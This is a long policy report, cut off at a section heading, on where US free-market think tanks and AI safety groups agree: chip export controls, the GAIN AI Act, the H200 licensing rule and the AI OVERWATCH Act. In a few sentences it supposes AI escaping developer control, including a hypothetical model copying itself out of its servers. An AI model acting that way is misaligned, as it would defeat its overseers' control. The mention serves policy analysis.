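# Where deregulatory think tanks and AI safety organizations agree on AI policy

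## The two camps and how to judge their agreements

Two kinds of organization do much of the arguing over artificial intelligence (AI) policy in Washington. Market-oriented groups are think tanks and advocacy groups that by default favor less regulation of AI. Safety-oriented groups mainly want to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, through research, advocacy or law. In 2024 the two sides fought bitterly over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They have since fought over whether states should regulate AI at all. But members of both have backed the same measures in five areas: limits on sales of AI chips to China, protection of AI laboratories from theft, screening of synthetic DNA orders, a government body able to test AI models, and modest disclosure rules for the companies that build them.

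An agreement between the two camps can rest on a shared threat model, where both back a policy because they expect the same harm by the same route. It can also be a tactical alignment, where their reasons differ and they should expect to split when those reasons favor different policies. Outsiders can't tell which kind it is when the camps sign a joint letter, but the difference becomes visible a year later, when a chip company objects or someone proposes the next bill.

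### The groups

The free-trade and libertarian wing includes six organizations. Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy network that Charles and David Koch founded, campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes government direction of technology, whichever party is in power. The R Street Institute argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build and release new things without asking first, while the law deals with harms as they arise. Digital Liberty, a project of Americans for Tax Reform, applies that group's small-government views to technology. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, wants Congress to set one national framework for AI. The Abundance Institute promotes emerging technologies and opposes rules that would slow them.

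The label fits less well further along. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a technology think tank on the right that wants old rules cleared away and also wants a government competent enough to watch the leading AI companies. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) takes no institutional positions, so its scholars speak for themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants faster science and technology, and often asks the government to spend or hire to get it; "deregulatory" is a word it may not accept. (FAI and IFP have both taken grants from philanthropists who also pay for AI safety work.)

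On the safety side, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit led by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies for federal safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks for more than any other group here. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) called for a moratorium on future systems that might escape human control and a mandatory off-switch on all advanced systems. Encode worries about bioweapons, harm to children, the erosion of liberty and AI that escapes human control. It works mostly through state law. It sponsored California's SB 53 and helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which regulate frontier AI companies.

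The Center for AI Safety says its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, while its policy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says its purpose is to advance policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against national security threats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) worked on weapons of mass destruction before it took up AI. Its biosecurity program focuses on AI mainly where it overlaps with biology, and NTI urged the administration to lead international work on screening DNA orders.

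Three further groups belong to neither camp, and people often mistake their support for that of the free-market right. FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is hawkish on foreign policy and wants to deny China the means to compete militarily. American Compass is economically nationalist. It favors tariffs and industrial policy, and has long argued against the free-market orthodoxy that Cato defends. It joined ARI in asking the Senate to make chip sellers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, as Chris MacKenzie announced in *ARI, American Compass Urge Senate to Keep GAIN AI Act in NDAA*. Humans First is populist and chaired by the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the group led a coalition asking President Trump for mandatory safety tests. A headline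 about conservatives working with AI safety advocates may refer to one of these three groups rather than to a deregulatory think tank.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on July 23, brings most of the measures together. It makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, by the count in Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, but by itself binds no company. Most of the recommendations concern building faster, with fewer federal rules, quicker permits for data centers, more AI inside the government, and more American technology sold to allies. The clauses that interest safety groups are scattered among these, a few bullets at a time.

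Chips get the most detail. Export controls require a government license to sell listed goods, here AI chips and chipmaking tools, to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants the licenses and enforces the rules. The White House asked Commerce and others to "explore" location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is in the country where its owner says it is. It wanted closer monitoring of countries through which chips are diverted, especially where BIS has no officer, and new controls on the component sub-systems of chipmaking machines. It also proposed using tariffs and trade rules against allies that fill the gap with their own sales. These measures would enforce and extend controls, but the plan has no clause on which chips are too advanced to sell to China, a question the government was facing at the time. In the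 same month, Nvidia's chief executive announced that the government had approved sales of the company's H20 chip there, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter issue *The AI Action Plan*.

The White House offered much less on the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In one bullet, the White House asks defense, homeland security and intelligence officials to work with leading developers against hackers and insiders. A stronger clause, on technical standards for data centers that can resist the most capable state attackers, covers only military and intelligence sites.

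Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of dangerous use. The White House used the word "require" for this measure. Any institution that takes federal research money would have to buy from providers that screen sequences and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of accepting the institution's word. Because the requirement is a condition of federal funding, it would not cover a laboratory with only private money. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins traced the condition through an earlier Trump order back to the Biden executive order on AI that Trump had revoked.

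The government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The White House gave it the lead in evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws define by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or both. CAISI is to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and to check adversaries' models for back doors. Part of the stated reason is that American models are ahead, so their dangers indicate what rivals will soon possess. CAISI does the testing "in partnership with" developers, who are not required to take part.

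The White House also wanted research on interpretability, the study of why a model produces its outputs, and on AI control, because the military cannot rely on unpredictable systems. This is the closest the plan comes to discussing loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop them.

The plan lacks the fifth measure, a transparency rule, which would require developers to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents without requiring government approval of the model itself. It only proposes a center for sharing threat information across critical infrastructure and gives some encouragement to share known vulnerabilities. The gap is a little odd because, according to Wikipedia, the primary staff drafter was Dean Ball, then a White House adviser. Nine months earlier, Ball had written the Foundation for American Innovation's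 *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The two publicly disagreed about SB 1047, but they agreed that frontier companies should tell the public when a model reaches a major new capability, publish the goals they train models to follow, publish their case for why a model won't cause a catastrophe, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They accepted either legal requirements or voluntary commitments. A more demanding scheme would add an independent verification organization, a licensed private body that audits developers against a public standard.

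The plan caused trouble over state law. Preemption is a federal law or order that displaces state laws on the same matter, and weeks earlier the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation. The White House tried a milder approach, in which agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding but leave "prudent laws" alone. Actual preemption needs Congress, which often legislates on technology through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense law to which members attach unrelated bills because it nearly always passes.

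### How each camp received it

Safety advocates had expected nothing from the AI Action Plan and were relieved. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, quotes Carson calling the plan "cautiously promising" and reports that Michael Kleinman of FLI found parts of it a step in the right direction. The Center for AI Safety listed eight sections that it thought would advance safety, including those on chips, testing and biosecurity. Charlie Bullock's (2025) commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put the testing of frontier models at the top of its list.

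Their complaints overlapped too. Carson, quoted by MacKenzie in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, described the plan as more oversight with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations", and objected to its pressure on states. The Center for AI Safety shared that objection. It also argued that selling the full range of American AI abroad could give dangerous capabilities to careless actors, and that the talk of a race for dominance was misleading. Kleinman called the plan's omission of loss of control a "missed opportunity".

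Market-oriented groups mostly focused on other parts of the plan. In a statement reprinted in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Brent Gardner of Americans for Prosperity praised the removal of "regulatory roadblocks" and the support for open-source AI, and asked Congress to write the plan into law. He did not mention chips, DNA or testing. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* lists cybersecurity among the plan's notable recommendations but none of those three, though it does mention "certain safety-related steps" for frontier systems as a possible part of a federal bill that would also preempt the states. In the American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan*, Angela Luna judged the plan a solid first step and also looked to Congress for action.

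Matt Mittelsteadt, a libertarian at the Cato Institute, welcomed the review of federal rules and the emphasis on cyber defense. He disliked the attempt to use government purchasing to steer models' politics. He also objected to the state-funding clause, because he thought the sum was too small to change any state's policy. The safety groups objected to the same clause for almost entirely unrelated reasons.

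A short launch-day statement is weak evidence of what a group opposes, and silence on DNA screening may only mean that nobody there works on DNA. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is the exception to the pattern. Its *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) praises deregulation, but also location verification, CAISI's testing role, biosecurity and research on AI control. FAI thought extremely powerful autonomous systems were plausible within 18 months, and said that leading laboratories' ability to omit or delay sharing relevant information with the government "shouldn't even be an option". It also read the plan's new threat-sharing center as a channel for AI companies to report incidents promptly, although the clause is about security information for critical infrastructure. Unlike ARI, FAI called the state-funding clause a reasonable incentive.

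The testing and research clauses also won approval easily. *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, from Public Knowledge, a consumer group in neither camp, rejects the plan as a whole but offers some praise for the work on evaluation and interpretability.

### Four tests

Four questions help to sort a shared threat model from a tactical alignment:

1. Do the stated reasons match?
2. Do both sides back the same text?
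3. Did their support survive opposition from industry or from a friendly White House?
4. Does it extend to the next, stronger step?

The reasons groups give are easy to compare, but groups writing to the White House tailor their reasons to that audience. Van Beek placed FLI's proposed moratorium under a heading about protecting the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI. The Center for AI Safety criticized the race narrative in July 2025, but its policy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had told the same administration in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* that America must "stay ahead in the race". A group can honestly hold both views, since it can want an American lead without liking the race. Still, matching phrases in two submissions are weak evidence that the groups share the same fears. What a group tells its own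 readers is better evidence, and so is detail about who does the harm and how. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argued for government testing because AI with advanced biological and cyber capabilities could do severe harm, and FAI named the same two dangers on its blog.

Asking what text the groups support helps avoid mistaking a shared slogan for agreement on policy. "Strong export controls" can mean a ban above some level of performance, a license, a tracking requirement or first refusal for American buyers, and groups that support the phrase may want quite different versions. Endorsements of the Action Plan are weak evidence of agreement because it has more than 90 recommendations, and groups could endorse it with different ones in mind. A joint letter on a named bill is stronger evidence, and so is a proposal that two opponents write together, as Ball and Kokotajlo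 did.

Another test is whether a group supports a measure even when someone powerful opposes it. In July 2025 a conservative group risked nothing by applauding the text, because the White House had written it. A group's response is more informative later, when Nvidia lobbies against a chip bill or when an administration that a free-market group otherwise likes takes the other side. A group can fail this test by going quiet, even if it never changes its position.

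The question about the next step works because someone who backs voluntary testing out of fear of AI-assisted pathogens, for example, has the same reason to want compulsory testing once companies start skipping voluntary tests. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) plainly reasons this way. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre welcomed a later Trump order on AI but immediately added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". But a group that opposes the next step may share the fear and distrust the remedy. Ball and Kokotajlo were equally unsure where AI was heading, and they still disagreed about one bill. A group's refusal therefore has to be read together with its stated reasons.

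A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a bill would require every developer of a frontier model to keep its weights on servers that meet a federal security standard. A free-market institute supports the bill because Chinese spies could copy the weights and use the model against American networks. A safety organization supports it for that reason and also because the model might someday copy itself out. They sign the same letter, and both keep lobbying after cloud companies complain about the cost and the White House sides with the companies. A year later, the sponsor proposes extending the standard to what a developer's own AI agents may do inside those servers. The safety organization signs on the same day. The institute declines because its concern was spies and it considers the agents the developer's business. The two groups had always shared a threat model for theft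 but never one for AI that escapes its developers' control, and the first bill hadn't required them to discuss the difference.

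## The GAIN AI Act and the 2025 dispute over chip sales to China

In September 2025, ARI and American Compass backed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act), a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Americans for Prosperity, Digital Liberty, the American Action Forum, Nvidia and the White House opposed it. ARI, a safety group, was therefore arguing against free-market groups, and its allies on the right were nationalists and China hawks.

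### How chip controls work

Whether a chip needs a license for China depends mainly on a score called total processing performance. BIS multiplies the number of calculations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works with. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Nvidia's H200 does 1,979 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license. A chip that scores 2,400, or even 1,600, also needs one if its performance density (the score relative to the area of silicon) is high enough. Without the density rule, a company could sell many small chips that together matched the performance of one restricted chip.

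Chip designers can also design around a published limit. Nvidia made the H20 for China by slowing a chip from the H200's family to 296 trillion calculations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368. The H20 is poor at training new models, which depends on calculation speed. It is competitive at some kinds of inference (running a finished model) because inference usually depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, which a limit on calculation alone doesn't restrict.

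A license requirement can amount to a ban or just paperwork, depending on how BIS reviews applications. BIS refuses by default under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each sale under case-by-case review. Policy can also change quickly. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in exchange for a 15 percent fee. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20, apparently to steer companies toward Chinese chips.

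### What the Act required

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, filed the Act in early September as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In November, they and four more senators from both parties introduced it as a separate bill. The November text, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), sets out the procedure in detail.

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell data-center chips to a Chinese cloud company. It must first announce publicly that the chips are available and give American buyers at least 15 business days to come forward. An American buyer that asks for some or all of them goes ahead of the Chinese company if it takes real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. Nvidia must then certify to BIS that it has no backlog of American orders, that it can't reasonably foresee the sale causing one in the next 12 months, and that it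 isn't offering foreign buyers better prices or terms. If Nvidia can't certify all this, BIS must refuse the export license.

Under the bill, even a single documented American order that Nvidia can't fill within normal lead times would count as a backlog. The bill also covers data-center chips with fast memory, whatever their processing score, so it applies to the H20.

The September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), was broader. It required a license for exports to every country outside certain listed groups, had no exception for chips built for uses other than data centers, and made sellers publish the price and quantity of a proposed Chinese sale. It also declared that the United States should deny licenses for chips scoring 4,800 or above. By November the sponsors had confined the license requirement to about two dozen countries of concern and dropped the duty to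 publish prices. They had also allowed "trusted" American companies to ship chips to their own data centers abroad without a license. Some of the argument over the Act is confusing because people were referring to different versions.

### The case for serving Americans first

In a September 9 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass argued that each Chinese order for chips would push an American startup or university further back in the queue. Chips for both countries draw on the same memory and packaging lines, and in late 2024 buyers had already booked Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, about a year ahead.

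Nvidia had replied to the Act by denying any real shortage. Brad Carson and Oren Cass, who signed for the two groups, quoted what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors in August: "Everything's sold out." They added that if chips were plentiful, the Act would hardly inconvenience Nvidia, which could fill its American orders and then sell to China. This is a good reply to Nvidia, but in making it they also conceded that the Act would keep few chips from China once supply caught up.

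The letter calls the Act an "America First pro-innovation, market-based approach" and bases its case on competition. It mentions national security in general terms, but not loss of control, engineered pathogens or any other route from advanced AI to catastrophe. ARI was writing to a Republican Senate, so its choice of reasons doesn't reveal all its motives. Still, more chips for American laboratories would speed up American AI development, and someone who mainly fears what those laboratories are building has no obvious reason to want that.

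Former national security officials wrote to Congress in support of the GAIN AI Act in the week that Trump met President Xi Jinping of China for trade talks. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* lists as signers Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser; David Feith and Chris McGuire, both formerly of the National Security Council; and Stewart Baker, a former assistant secretary of homeland security. Carson and Cass also signed. Pottinger's reasons are clearer from what he later told Congress about the H200. He warned that sales would help China with nuclear weapons design, cyberwarfare, autonomous drones and surveillance, as Esposito and Sergi (2026) report in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. He feared what the Chinese military would do with the chips, while Carson, in a statement on the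 letter, supported the bill as a way to give American laboratories what they needed to build the best AI.

### The free-trade case

The opponents' economic argument was that a chip company that loses foreign sales has less to spend on research. In Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?*, Mario Ottero pointed out that the first copy of a new chip costs billions and each further copy costs comparatively little, so foreign sales help pay for the next design. The American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* put China's share of 2024 revenue at 13 percent for Nvidia and 24 percent for AMD, the other large American designer of AI chips.

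They also feared that customers turned away by American firms would buy from foreign rivals. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would win orders and use the money to improve its products. Ottero cited research in which foreign firms hit by export restrictions increased their patenting in related technologies by 65 percent. James Erwin of Digital Liberty thought that controls contradict the wish to have the world build on American technology. Naval summarized Erwin's argument in *Digital Liberty Op-Ed in RealClearMarkets*, writing that Washington can't get the world to buy American chips by prohibiting it from buying them. Erwin also doubted that any control would keep the chips out of Chinese hands for long.

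Writers for two research institutions outside both camps came to similar conclusions. In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), trade attorney Thomas Howell called the Act protectionism. He compared it to the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in its last days and Trump rescinded before companies had to comply. Howell quoted Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, who called bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei", and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, who had said in July that the country had more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

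The commentary in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) focused on the effect on bargaining. A Chinese buyer who knows that an American can step in and take the chips at the last moment will offer less for them, or won't spend the time negotiating. The piece also argued that officials could use hindsight to punish a company for failing to foresee a backlog, and that electricity now limits American AI more than chips do. It quoted Microsoft's finance chief, who said the company had been short of space and power rather than processors. (Microsoft nevertheless supported the Act. The exemption for "trusted" companies would suit a firm that builds data centers abroad, though that needn't be why.)

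Several of these objections fit the September text much better than the November one. Ottero repeated a claim by the Semiconductor Industry Association that the Act would extend restrictions to more than 140 countries and to chips for gaming consoles. That fear was understandable given the September text's wide license requirement, but the November text excludes gaming chips and most of those countries. Publicizing a deal's price would weaken a seller's bargaining position, but under the November text sellers need not disclose prices, customers or contract terms. Supporters oversimplified as well. ARI and American Compass told the Senate that the Act placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. That was true of the rule giving American buyers priority, but under the September text, partners outside the exempt groups would still have needed licenses.

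The American Action Forum raised an objection that revising the text didn't answer: large cloud companies buy most advanced chips, and startups and universities go without because they can't afford them. Giving them priority doesn't solve that problem, and the November bill forbids officials to favor one American buyer over another. The chips withheld from China would probably have gone to the same few cloud companies.

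Americans for Prosperity and the American Action Forum accepted some export controls but wanted them to be narrow, evidence-based and limited to clear security threats. Neither gave a performance score above which a chip becomes a threat, so it is hard to tell how much their positions differed from support for a ban on only the newest chips.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) took the opposite side on sales to China. In October 2025 Adamson, Khan and colleagues, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, warned that selling a cut-down Blackwell chip called the B30A would dramatically shrink the American lead in computing power. IFP's December report made a similar case about the H200. Both reports are about whether to sell the chips at all, and neither is an endorsement of giving American buyers first access. The Foundation for American Innovation's praise for location verification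 isn't one either, because support for checking where chips are doesn't imply support for offering them to Americans first. The opposition of three free-market groups also doesn't establish where the Cato Institute, R Street, the Abundance Institute, the conservative Heritage Foundation or the American Enterprise Institute's individual scholars stood.

### How much computing power, for how much money

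The two sides disagree about the tradeoff in selling chips to China. The sales give China computing power, and they give American companies revenue and perhaps some hold over their customers. Published figures allow a rough estimate of each.

An H200 does 6.7 times as many calculations a second as an H20. Both chips belong to the Hopper generation. IFP estimated that all the Hopper and Blackwell chips installed worldwide at the end of 2025 could together do about 21.4 sextillion 8-bit calculations a second. The table compares that total with three quantities of H200s. Esposito and Sergi report that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million for 2026. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts American approvals at nearly 880,000 chips. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes about 600,000 H200s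 waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

| Quantity of H200s | Sextillion calculations per second | H20s needed to match | Share of worldwide installed total, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (held in Hong Kong) | 1.2 | 4.0 million | 6% |
| 880,000 (approved) | 1.7 | 5.9 million | 8% |
| 2 million (ordered) | 4.0 | 13.4 million | 18% |

The middle row is approximate because the approvals include some AMD chips, but the approved chips would have had about four times the computing power of all the H20s IFP thought were in use combined.

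IFP expected Chinese factories to make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as America in 2026, and Huawei didn't plan to match the H200 until late 2027. IFP estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much newly made computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, and that unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

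Chip sales to China shrink America's advantage quickly, mostly because China's base is so small. On IFP's low figure, America has 21 units of new computing power to China's 1. If China buys 4 units and the factories have capacity to spare, America still has 21 units and China has 5, so the advantage falls to about 4.2 times. If every chip sold to China is one that an American would have bought, America has 17 units and the advantage falls to 3.4 times. The GAIN AI Act dealt only with the chips taken from Americans, which account for little of the loss. While Nvidia had unfilled American orders, the Act would have been almost a ban. Once supply was ample, Nvidia could have waited three weeks, signed the certificate and asked BIS for a license like anyone else.

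Business Today reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2.2 percent of its data-center revenue, though the Financial Express notes that the sum covers all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper products. Those two numbers imply total data-center revenue of roughly $109 billion for the quarter. Huang had estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. If Nvidia took all of it, that would be about 11 percent of its data-center revenue at the same pace. That is a lot of money, but Nvidia isn't likely to run short of research funds with the other 89 percent. During a shortage, the loss would be smaller still, because American customers would have bought most of the chips that China didn't get. The argument is stronger for AMD, which depended more on China.

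The argument about dependence is harder to settle with numbers. Free traders want Chinese developers to keep building on American chips and software, which would weaken demand for Huawei's. IFP replied that Beijing would support its own chip industry through purchasing mandates and subsidies, whatever chips Washington allowed to be sold there. If so, China would get American computing power on top of Huawei's output, and Huawei would keep most of its customers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, also argued that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

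Some Chinese commentators shared the free traders' belief that American chips create dependence. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, opponents of buying the H200 feared returning to a dependence that China had only recently escaped, and cited the H20 as proof that Washington could withdraw access at any time. This supports the free traders on the value of dependence, but it also suggests that their strategy has a limit, because a government that fears depending on a rival's chips can refuse to buy them, as Beijing had already done with the H20.

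IFP's numbers are rough estimates. Its wide range for unlimited sales reflects uncertainty about Chinese demand and about how quickly American developers will learn to use Blackwell's fastest mode. Its estimate of Chinese production assumes that America and its allies keep their controls on chipmaking machines. According to Howell, Sacks thought Chinese chipmakers were expanding fast enough to compete abroad soon. IFP cited a forecast that the factory making Huawei's processors would nearly triple its output of them during 2026, but the base is so low that tripled output would still be a small fraction of American production.

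### From the Senate vote to the H200 rule

By late September, Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop the Act, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate still passed the defense bill with the Act included on October 9, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote was on the whole bill, so it doesn't prove that 77 senators supported the Act.

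The House bill had no such provision, so the two chambers had to negotiate. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied against the provision. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that by November 20 White House officials were asking Congress to reject it. In early December the negotiators left it out. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the omission a major win for Nvidia and noted that China hawks had already turned to the SAFE Chips Act, which would freeze the existing restrictions for 30 months.

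ARI and its allies kept lobbying even after the White House opposed them. The free-market groups didn't have to show whether they would do the same, because the administration agreed with them on this question.

Trump announced on December 8, within days of the Act's removal, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800 and qualifies. By IFP's figures, the B30A would score around 30,000, which is too high to qualify.

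The administration attached several conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are what the exporter claims. The total sent to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

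That last condition is close to the main demand of the GAIN AI Act, which the same administration had just helped to defeat. The Act would have given American buyers public notice and a right to step in, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not have waived either. The January rule leaves the judgment to BIS, which can change the rule without congressional approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the rule in a BIS press release, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

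The government's 25 percent share comes from a separate proclamation that Trump signed on January 14. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the share is a duty on imports. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, and the testing condition forces them to pass through the United States on the way to China, so they incur the duty. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose this route. A volume cap, a guarantee for domestic buyers and a 25 percent duty are hard to reconcile with the open markets that Americans for Prosperity had asked for.

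In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that chip exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By May the government had approved the sale of 272,000 chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Eastland and Ford noted in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent, which had permission to buy 150,000, was already on the Pentagon's list of companies accused of aiding China's military. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000.

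Beijing restricted imports too, and on November 17, 2026, Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. China had received far less computing power than IFP's scenario of unlimited sales assumed, and Nvidia had earned far less there than Huang's figure of $50 billion a year. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* reported that on November 29 Trump was still saying he didn't want China to have Blackwell chips. By then members of Congress had proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review such exports itself.

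## The 2026 bills on chip tracking and congressional review of exports

The AI OVERWATCH Act was one of three export bills that moved through Congress together in 2026. The Chip Security Act would make companies track chips after they leave the country, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. All three are meant to deny China computing power, whereas the GAIN AI Act mostly gave American buyers priority.

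### Reviewing chip sales like arms sales

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act eleven days after Trump announced the H200 decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), he modeled it on the way Congress oversees arms sales, and it covered every chip at least as capable as the H20. Banks and Warren, the sponsors of the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate version of Mast's bill with two more senators from each party on April 30, 2026, according to FDD Action (2026), which endorsed it.

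The fullest public version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered in June. It divides data-center chips into two classes. A company needs a license to sell a "covered" chip to China, and Congress can review the sale first. BIS must refuse every application to sell a "restricted" chip.

| Chip | Processing score | Treatment in the June text |
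|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Covered, because of its fast memory |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Covered |
| B30A (cut-down Blackwell) | about 30,000 | Restricted, because it scores 21,000 or more |
| Any new chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 | 4,800 or more | Restricted |

The rule in the last row would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H20. It looks odd because it would ban a new chip with a third of the H200's score while leaving the H200 open to licensing.

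Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 H200s to Alibaba and BIS is inclined to approve the license. At least 30 days before doing so, BIS must send two congressional committees the application, including the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. It must certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking. That would be hard to certify for Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. BIS must also certify that the sale won't leave Americans short of chips or memory, and that it won't reduce the American advantage over China in installed computing power. No sale could meet that last condition if it were read literally, because every chip sent to China reduces the advantage a little. BIS would presumably read it to mean that the sale won't reduce the advantage by much.

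Congress can then block the sale by enacting a joint resolution. The resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, so lawmakers would rarely stop a sale that the White House wanted. The review would be more useful for notifying them of a sale in time to object.

The June text also cancels existing licenses for covered chips and freezes new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gives Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It sets no deadline for the strategy, so H200 sales would stop for as long as the department took to write it. Among other things, the department must judge whether China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. Free traders and the Institute for Progress argued over this question in 2025.

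The bill would also benefit exporters. Like the GAIN AI Act, it would exempt "trusted" American companies from needing a license for chips sent to their own data centers in most countries, provided they keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and meet security and ownership rules.

### How long the Blackwell ban lasts

Published accounts of the bill disagree about whether its ban on the best chips is permanent. The June text sets no end date. But starting 24 months after the department submits its strategy, BIS may change the technical definition of a restricted chip if the change wouldn't harm national security, a majority of the government's export policy committee approves, and BIS consults Congress first. BIS could then raise the threshold enough to move Blackwell chips into the covered class and start licensing them, so a reporter could fairly describe the ban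 as either permanent or lasting two years.

In July, the Senate shortened the period from two years to 18 months. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes Trump's existing prohibition as "extended" for 18 months, and the earlier two-year figure comes from a news report that the office reposted the next day under the heading *Tech*. Lau, Frame and colleagues later wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that an updated draft would ban the sales permanently. On December 4, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the version headed for the final defense bill would block Blackwell-class chips for "at least 18 months".

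"At least" suggests a ban with no expiry date that BIS may relax after 18 months, which would make most of these accounts compatible. It could also mean an 18-month ban that Congress hopes to renew. Negotiators had not released the final text by then. If the ban expires, its supporters will need a new law in mid-2028 to extend it. If BIS may relax it after 18 months, the ban stays in place until BIS decides to do so and defends that decision to Congress.

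### Checking where a chip is

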